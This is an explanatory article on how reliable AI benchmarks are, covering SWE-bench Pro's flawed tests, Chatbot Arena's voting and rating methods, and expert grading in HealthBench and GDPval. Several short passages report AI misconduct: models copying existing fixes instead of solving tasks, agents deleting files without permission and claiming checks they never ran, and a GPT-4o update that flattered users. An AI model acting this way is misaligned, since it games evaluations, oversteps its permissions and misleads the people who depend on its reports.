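The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, an independent reviewer who had checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude advised against switching to it. Many of the tests hardly checked the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests used one. In another task, from a project called flipt, a test requires the result of a bug. An operator was supposed to return "true" when a value was not on a list, but the developers had accidentally made it do the opposite. The test therefore requires "false" for the number 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], even though 3 is not on the list. The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a correct solution fails.

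In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter checked the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell whether a developer could have worked out an unstated detail from the surrounding code. A researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they read the AI analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

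OpenAI describes four main kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the developer's own solution | Correct patches fail |
| The description omits something that the tests check | Correct patches fail |
| The description misleads the model or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the description fail |
| Tests barely check the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

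The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a small contradiction in a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two. The engineers and the agents differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

### Scale AI's revised version

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a new version made with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. AI audits flagged likely problems, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them.

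| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or setup | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Altogether the changes affected 66% of the tasks, but many of the repairs to grading software were technical and may not have changed any model's result. Excluding the first and last rows leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may have found fault with different tasks.

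When a description left out a detail that the tests checked, the engineers added it to the description and didn't change the tests. A second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or fix then had to solve the new version from the text. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", while models reasonably answered "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it once the description said to drop ".app".

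Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. These scores call for some caution because part of the review started from failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so problems that affected those two models were more likely to be found. Starting from failures also makes weak tests harder to find, since a patch that wrongly passes isn't counted as a failure. Dan and colleagues list 34 tasks with insufficient tests, about half as many as OpenAI's engineers had counted, so some weak tests probably remain. The original fixes are also still public, and models may have memorized them.

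Some models had also copied existing fixes from a project's history instead of writing their own, which the new version tries to prevent. This copying had led Artificial Analysis to replace SWE-bench Pro in its rankings with DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, with tests that check what a program does rather than how its code is organised.

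Newly written tasks can still be ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) classifies the descriptions of 29 DeepSWE tasks as incomplete. An incomplete description doesn't necessarily make correct patches fail. In the two cases the paper examines closely, the official tests don't check the unclear point, and every attempt passed.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Even a good set of tests checks only part of what a project needs. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. The patches had all passed the tests, and the maintainers were not told who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier.

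The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test scores. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

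METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study of two other projects, had found a similar gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

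Neither study proves that the models could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

### What a pass and a fail show

How much a single result reveals depends on how good the model is. Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and had a judge model decide which patches solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve sells a competing view of these tasks through its own benchmark, and the sample is small, but the rates are useful for a rough calculation. If they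 apply equally to every model, the results are as follows:

| Share of the model's patches that are correct | Score on the tests | Passing patches that are correct | Failing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 69% | 6% |
| 50% | 42% | 90% | 21% |
| 80% | 63% | 97% | 51% |
| 95% | 73% | 99% | 83% |

When a weak model fails the tests, its patch is nearly always wrong, but most of a very strong model's failures are correct patches that the tests reject. This may help explain why METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. The models it studied were weaker than today's, although the 27 issues were also few and not a random sample.

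A strong model's passing patch almost certainly fixes the problem as described. But "correct" in the table doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge the patch, or that the model worked out the solution from the issue.

If the tests reject correct patches as often as Datacurve estimated, a model whose patches were all correct would score 76%, yet the best score on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%. Either the tests reject fewer correct patches than that, or leading models often supply details that the descriptions leave out. The models could remember those details or infer them from how the rest of the project is written. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to produce the missing details from the issue alone, then with the project's code as well, and comparing models trained before and after the fix became public.

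## Votes from the public: Chatbot Arena

Software tests can check whether a program refuses past dates, but people have to judge whether a wedding speech is moving or a travel plan appealing. Chatbot Arena lets anyone judge language models' answers and ranks the models by the votes. Because the votes replace an answer key, the score formula from the first section doesn't apply.

### How the voting works

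LMSYS, a research group from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. The site later became LMArena, and it took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026, according to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, picked by the site, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and comparisons in which visitors chose the models.

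By June 2026, Arena (2026) had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. It now has separate leaderboards for images, video, web design and other tasks, but the best-known one still ranks text answers. A publicly available model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters on the votes. One limits how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name, and a third drops voters whose choices look arbitrary.

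Much less is known about who the voters are. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, analysed the first 240,000 votes, from about 90,000 users. They expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Of the conversations, 77% were in English. The prompts were varied. A program sorted them into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1%. The voting public is now much larger and may well be different. In November 2025, Arena classed only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level.

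### From votes to ratings

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a single number for its strength, and assumes that the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between two models' numbers. Arena uses the same scale as chess ratings. If one model leads another by *D* points, the probability that it wins a vote is

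*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, so *P* = 1 / 1.562, or 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 27 | 53.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The first two rows use actual gaps from the leaderboard. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505, and Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a 27-point lead, Claude Fable 5 would lose about 46 of every 100 votes against Qwen3.8 Max.

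A program searches for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. The resulting 200-point gap implies that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair.

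The prediction can be wrong. If A and C do meet and A wins only 60 of 100 votes, no set of ratings fits all three results, so the program can only approximate them. This can easily happen when models are good at different things. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a judge model in place of voters. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. An overall rating averages over such differences, so it depends on what visitors ask.

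Ratings also have sampling error. Claude Fable 5's rating of 1507, based on 27,189 votes, had a margin of error of 5 points either way. For a new model with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard formula gives a margin of about 22 points, nearly the gap between first and 22nd place.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating estimates how often Arena's visitors will prefer a model's answer to another model's on the prompts they choose to write. It doesn't measure whether either answer is true. If both models invent a court case, the more convincing invention can still win the vote.

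Chatbot Arena's ratings don't show whether either answer in a comparison was good, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between models' scores. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a "both are bad" vote can't lower both models' scores at once.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found an advantage to this limitation. They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models, such as dated versions and models with published weights. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. For fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner stayed flat in 2024, when most of the voting took place.

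The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, so it was not just due to fussier people joining. Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, difficulty and subject of the prompts, but their data did not include the prompts themselves, so the controls may have missed some ways in which people's questions got harder. They attribute the rise to people getting used to better models. An average model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against an average one from May 2023. The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site did not reflect this improvement, since it was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

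### Length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In an analysis from August 2024, Arena's Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang tried to separate this preference from the rest of a model's appeal, a method they called style control. They added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

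Each *x* is a difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and each *β* measures how much voters reward that difference. The program estimates the strengths and the *β*s together. A model's style-controlled rating is its estimated strength after adjusting for these differences in style.

The researchers used length and three kinds of formatting (headings, lists and bold text). Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, while the other three were all about 0.03 or less. They measured each difference in standard deviations. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%, the same as a 43-point lead would give it.

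GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked above some much larger ones, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 Arena published a similar analysis of tone and found that voters also favoured a positive tone and emojis.

Style control can remove some of the credit an answer deserves for thoroughness. An answer may be longer because it covers a case the other one omits, and the regression doesn't distinguish this from padding. Flattery and false confidence also continue to affect the rating unless someone finds a way to measure them. The effects of style differ between tasks too, which is why Arena stopped applying style control by default to its leaderboard for models with web search in August 2025.

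Arena has used the same method for other biases. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary conversations with a single chosen model, 10% of which now turn into anonymous comparisons partway through. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

### Comparing votes with experts and with facts

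Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having graduate students at UC Berkeley judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they looked up facts online and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79 to 90%. The paper describes this as high agreement and concludes that the votes are of decent quality.

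But everyone chose GPT-4 Turbo most of the time, so much of this agreement would have occurred by chance. The win rates in the paper make it possible to estimate Cohen's kappa, assuming that every comparison had a winner:

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
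| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

Agreement beyond chance was mostly weak, and in one case it was weak even between the experts. These estimates are uncertain because few comparisons went against GPT-4 Turbo, but they give little support to the idea that an individual vote is as good as an expert's judgment.

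A ranking can be reliable even if some votes aren't, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of votes, but mistakes that consistently favour one side don't. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the original votes against Llama 2, but 87% and 89% of the experts' judgments. On Arena's scale, fact-checking increased GPT-4 Turbo's lead from about 254 points to between 329 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

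Arena studied factual accuracy on a much larger scale in July 2026. It drew about 130,000 comparisons from the text leaderboard and 40,000 from the search leaderboard, and used language models to extract more than 2 million claims that someone could check on the web. AI agents with a search engine then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the text comparisons, 87% of the claims were true. The answer with the higher average probability won the comparison on factuality, and Arena calculated factuality ratings from these wins the same way it calculates ratings from votes.

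Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the two ratings and called them "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. Most of the voters' favorite models lost points as factuality got more weight. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply.

This is the best evidence so far that a high rating gives little information about accuracy, but factuality is defined narrowly here. The method averages over claims, so an answer with one safe claim can beat an answer with nine true claims and one false one, even if the second is far more useful. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose to any other answer. The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers. The main ranking still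 leaves factuality out, but visitors can now switch on a combined ranking in which it counts for 25% by default.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model second on the leaderboard. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. Many of the experimental version's answers were long and chatty, with a lot of emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not read the rules the way LMArena expected companies to. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

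The two versions presumably had much the same knowledge, so most of the difference probably came from how they presented it. The difference is large, yet a change in presentation needn't make any answer more correct. Style control adjusts for only a few measurable features, but companies can train their models on whatever voters like.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers part of this problem. A company that wants a score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version.

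### Private testing and The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed that the experimental Maverick was part of a wider practice. Companies could test unreleased models on the site under code names, see the results privately and publish only the model they liked best. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues argued that this practice inflates scores and favours companies with the resources to submit many variants.

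Picking the best of several results can inflate a score in two ways, the first of which is luck. With 3,000 votes each, the ratings of equally good variants would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The best of ten would come out about 10 points too high on average, and the best of fifty about 14. Arena's own analysis gave a similar figure, about 11 points after 50 tests. Arena pointed out in its reply that this advantage shrinks as new votes come in after the release.

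Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to show a gain of about 100 points from picking the best of ten variants. A gain that large requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, and chance alone could not produce one that large.

Variants can also differ in how much voters really like them, and this second advantage doesn't fade. If a company tests ten tones and publishes the most popular, new voters will like it too. Arena approves of this testing because it helps companies find their best models. But a university team with one model gets one attempt, so the ranking partly reflects how many variants each developer could test. It also encourages developers to choose the variant voters like most, which may not be the most accurate.

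The second complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was about unequal access to data. Every comparison gives a developer a real prompt, and often a vote, to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on a mixture with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

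Arena replied that this result wasn't evidence about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of voters. This is a fair reason to think the gain on the leaderboard may be smaller. However, Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, so training on Arena's data probably improves a model's score with Arena's voters at least a little. Arena also wrote that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that larger companies get more data because they have more models.

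Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this business had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) treated the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. The current policy marks any privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but developers may still test several variants and publish one, and they still receive conversation data from private tests.

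### How few votes can change the leader

A model that leads by 2 points should win about 503 of 1,000 votes against the model in second place. If four of those 503 had gone to the second model instead, it would have won 501.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) tested whether removing a few votes would change real rankings. Checking every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on a close pair of models. They then removed those votes, recalculated the ratings and checked whether the order changed. In one set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two was enough to change which model came first. In MT-bench, which has 2,575 judgments by expert annotators on carefully written prompts, it took 83, or about 3%.

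This is a worst case, because the researchers looked for the votes that mattered most. Losing two random votes would hardly ever change anything. The result mainly confirms what the margins of error already imply, that the top models are too close to separate. This matters because companies advertise first place, and few announcements mention the margin of error.

Deliberate manipulation takes more votes than that, but not a huge number. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can usually work out which model wrote an anonymous answer, and then always vote for the same company's models. In a simulation of the leaderboard, around a thousand such votes could move a model up several places. Arena limits the number of votes per network address, uses software to block bots and looks for suspicious voting patterns.

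### When preference is the thing to measure

For some requests, what people like is the right standard. If someone asks for a birthday poem or a friendlier version of an email, the better answer is the one they prefer. On such prompts, pleasing the reader is the ability being measured, so agreement with voters and capability are the same thing. An expert panel would arguably be a worse judge, since the poem isn't written for them.

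The same defence applies to style. Arena argues that communicating well is essential in a chat, and that rewarding style isn't a mistake in itself. A clear answer is more helpful than a dense one with the same content.

The votes measure what Arena's visitors prefer at the moment they vote. A hospital or a law firm may want something quite different. Visitors also vote right after reading, before they have sent the email or tried the recipe, so their votes don't show whether they would still be glad of the answer a month later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although people who tested it beforehand had seemed to like it.

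The defence is weakest for questions of fact. Someone who asks about the side effects of a drug wants a true answer, and would change their vote if they learned that the answer they chose was false. Their vote is only a guess at which answer is true. This problem probably grows as models improve, because the mistakes that remain are harder for visitors to spot.

One response is to ask better-informed voters. SciArena collects votes on answers that use published papers to address scientific questions, and Copilot Arena collects votes from programmers inside their code editors. *DSArena* (2026) applies voting to complete data-analysis reports, and records voters' reasons and objective features of each report. These records should make it easier to tell whether people vote for the analysis or the layout.

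Arena itself now relies less on votes for longer tasks. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading the finished file, asking for another attempt or correcting the agent. In October it added an Alignment Index based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. Arena (2026) reports that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. Someone voting on the final answer might easily have missed these failures.

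## Experts' grading criteria and preferences: HealthBench and GDPval

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can say which answer they prefer, but few can tell which of two medical answers is safer. In 2025 OpenAI released two benchmarks that rely on experts. For HealthBench, physicians listed in advance what a good reply to each health question should contain. For GDPval, professionals compared a model's finished work with another professional's and chose the better one.

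Experts' time is expensive, so a judge model grades responses in HealthBench and can do so in GDPval. The scores therefore depend on how closely the judge model's grades match those of experts, and on whether experts agree with one another enough for their grades to be a useful standard.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message the model has to answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports 48,562 physician-written criteria, or about ten per conversation.

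Each criterion describes something a reply might contain and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Useful content earns points, while errors and dangerous advice lose them. The judge model, GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets it out, is

*s* = (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …) / (sum of the positive *w*s)

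where *w* is the number of points for a criterion and *z* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has just swallowed a button battery but seems fine. Here is an invented rubric with two replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to go to an emergency department at once | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Warns against making the child vomit | +6 | Met | Met |
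| Explains that the battery can burn the throat within hours | +5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests bringing the battery's packaging | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Says it is fine to wait at home for symptoms | −9 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 21/25 = 84% | 6/25 = 24% |

Reply B could lead to the child's death, but it still scores above zero because it gets the details right. In a longer rubric with 50 positive points, the same dangerous advice would lower the score by only 18 percentage points instead of 36. The score also depends heavily on individual verdicts. If the judge overlooks the sentence about waiting at home, Reply B's score rises from 24% to 60%.

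A reply can score below zero on a single HealthBench conversation, but the overall score, which is the average over all conversations, has a floor of zero. In results OpenAI published for GPT-5, the thinking version scored 67.2% and GPT-4o scored 32.0%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of more challenging conversations, they scored 46.2% and 0.0%. GPT-4o's average on that set may have been negative before the floor was applied.

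OpenAI also had physicians write replies, and reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is limited evidence that the models give better advice, because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion than a short one, and a doctor may well write three sentences where a model writes a page.

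A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks from real conversations between clinicians and a model. It adjusts scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. *MDIA* (2026) lists 0.590 as the best published score, achieved by OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians. It also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models publishes the benchmark.

### How far physicians agree on a verdict

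To test the judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether a reply met a criterion in 29,511 cases, with two to five physicians judging each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so it penalises a judge that always gives the more common answer. Since 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a judge that always said "met" would agree with 77% of them but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

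Physicians' verdicts match their colleagues' no better than AI judges' verdicts do. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each physician's verdicts with those of colleagues on the same cases and found an agreement score of 0.672. Gemma-4-31B, a judge model much smaller than the leading ones, scored 0.698.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had only two physicians, so a pair agreed roughly 78% of the time. If each physician had said "met" at random 77% of the time, they would still have agreed on 65% of the cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore a little under 0.4.

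Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Whether a physician was strict or lenient hardly mattered, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Benchmark makers could reduce some of the disagreement by adding details to the conversations, but most of it would probably remain, because missing context explained only about 3% of it.

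All these figures come from 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply properly refers an emergency. Nearly all of HealthBench's other criteria are specific to one conversation, and the judge's reliability on those is less clear. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma instead of GPT-4.1 to grade an OpenAI model, the score on the general criteria fell by 6.4 points, but Gemma was more lenient on the specific ones. So two judges can agree with physicians about equally well on the tested criteria and still produce different scores.

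### Criteria that depend on the country

A list of criteria also records local medical practice and one group's priorities. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not clearly explaining why some criteria are worth more than others, and for not formally linking the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. Some criteria are vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves the judge to decide how much certainty is too much.

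Grading by criteria still seems to work better than asking a judge model for one overall mark. In a small check with two physicians, *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that criterion-based scores correlated with the physicians' own scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for overall marks.

The dependence on local practice is clear when a benchmark is adapted for another country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Translation alone leaves foreign emergency numbers, guidelines and medicines in the criteria. A reply that correctly tells someone in Japan to ring 119 may get no credit because the criterion specifies a different number. Replacing names can make a criterion wrong. In one case, a criterion deducted points for a false statement about a cough syrup's ingredients. The same statement was true of the Japanese product, so changing only the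 name would have penalised an accurate reply.

The researchers graded the same replies with both the translated and the adapted criteria. Where the wording of a criterion had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped. Regrading alone flipped 7.3%, because the judge isn't perfectly consistent. The ranking of 18 models stayed similar (Kendall's tau of 0.82), so a developer choosing between models might notice nothing wrong, even though some replies that lost points were correct for Japan.

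Two physicians who had not worked on a case reviewed its adapted criteria, and both accepted 93.6% of them without changes. But when they judged whether a model's reply met the criteria, they agreed on only 75.6% of the verdicts (kappa = 0.51).

### GDPval's blind comparisons

GDPval's main form of grading does not use a list of required content. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work. They supplied a request, any files it needed and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

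OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and had professionals in the same occupations grade the results. The graders saw the request and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work by how well it fulfilled the request. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content, so the graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

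Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. It was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. Presentation affected the results. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, look at the pages it had made and avoid wordiness raised its win rate by five percentage points. That gain isn't necessarily superficial, because a client who orders a slide deck wants readable slides.

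Those models are now well over a year old. A newer version of the test, GDPval-AA, has a judge model compare the work of two AI systems and turns the results into ratings like Chatbot Arena's. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports a rating of 1612 for WorkPilot-27B, which its researchers trained for professional tasks, and 975 for Qwen3.6-27B. On Arena's scale, that gap means WorkPilot-27B should win about 97.5% of their comparisons. The ratings don't show how often a professional would beat either model.

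### What a win rate above 50% means

On MMLU, a model can at best match the recorded answers. GDPval instead compares the model's work with a human's on the same task. The model can win by doing the task better or differently, so its score isn't capped at human level.

Whether a score of 50% means that a model equals a professional depends on how ties count. Suppose a model wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45%. It wins or ties 55% of the time, yet the graders preferred the human more often. If two equally good professionals tied 20% of the time, each would win or tie 60% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win puts parity at 50% and gives this model 45%.

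Even if a model wins a clear majority of comparisons, each one is against a single piece of work by one professional. A more careful colleague might have beaten both, and one can win even if both are poor. The win rate also doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss. A model might win 60% of comparisons by a small margin and lose the other 40% because it got the figures badly wrong, and an employer could reasonably prefer the human.

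The tasks are also more clearly specified than most work, because the model gets all the necessary information at the start and never has to ask a client for clarification. A win rate above 50% would therefore be strong evidence that experienced people usually prefer the model's work on well-specified computer tasks, but it wouldn't show that the model could replace the person who does the job.

### Judge models as stand-ins

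Evaluating one model requires nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, which takes graders about 2,000 hours. OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour, so evaluating each model cost at least about $80,000. A judge model can do the same work continuously for far less money, so most benchmarks with open-ended answers now use one.

The usual argument for trusting judge models goes back to MT-Bench, a 2023 set of conversation prompts. Borgohain and Mariathas recount that judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers have used the same comparison ever since, accepting a judge as a substitute for people if it agrees with them as well as they agree among themselves.

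OpenAI built a judge for GDPval from GPT-5, and gave it a rubric for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts *H* and *A* is

1 − |*H* − *A*|

so a tie counts as half agreement with either winner. Human graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on this measure, and the judge agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

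The gap between the judge and human graders is proportionally larger when measured from the 50% agreement expected by chance. Human graders were 20.8 points above that level and the judge was 15.7 points above it, or roughly three quarters as far. The judge, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less well with people on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research showing that models often favour their own answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* adds two other known biases, towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position.

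OpenAI still recommends human experts for GDPval and describes the judge as experimental.

### How pooled labels can flatter a judge

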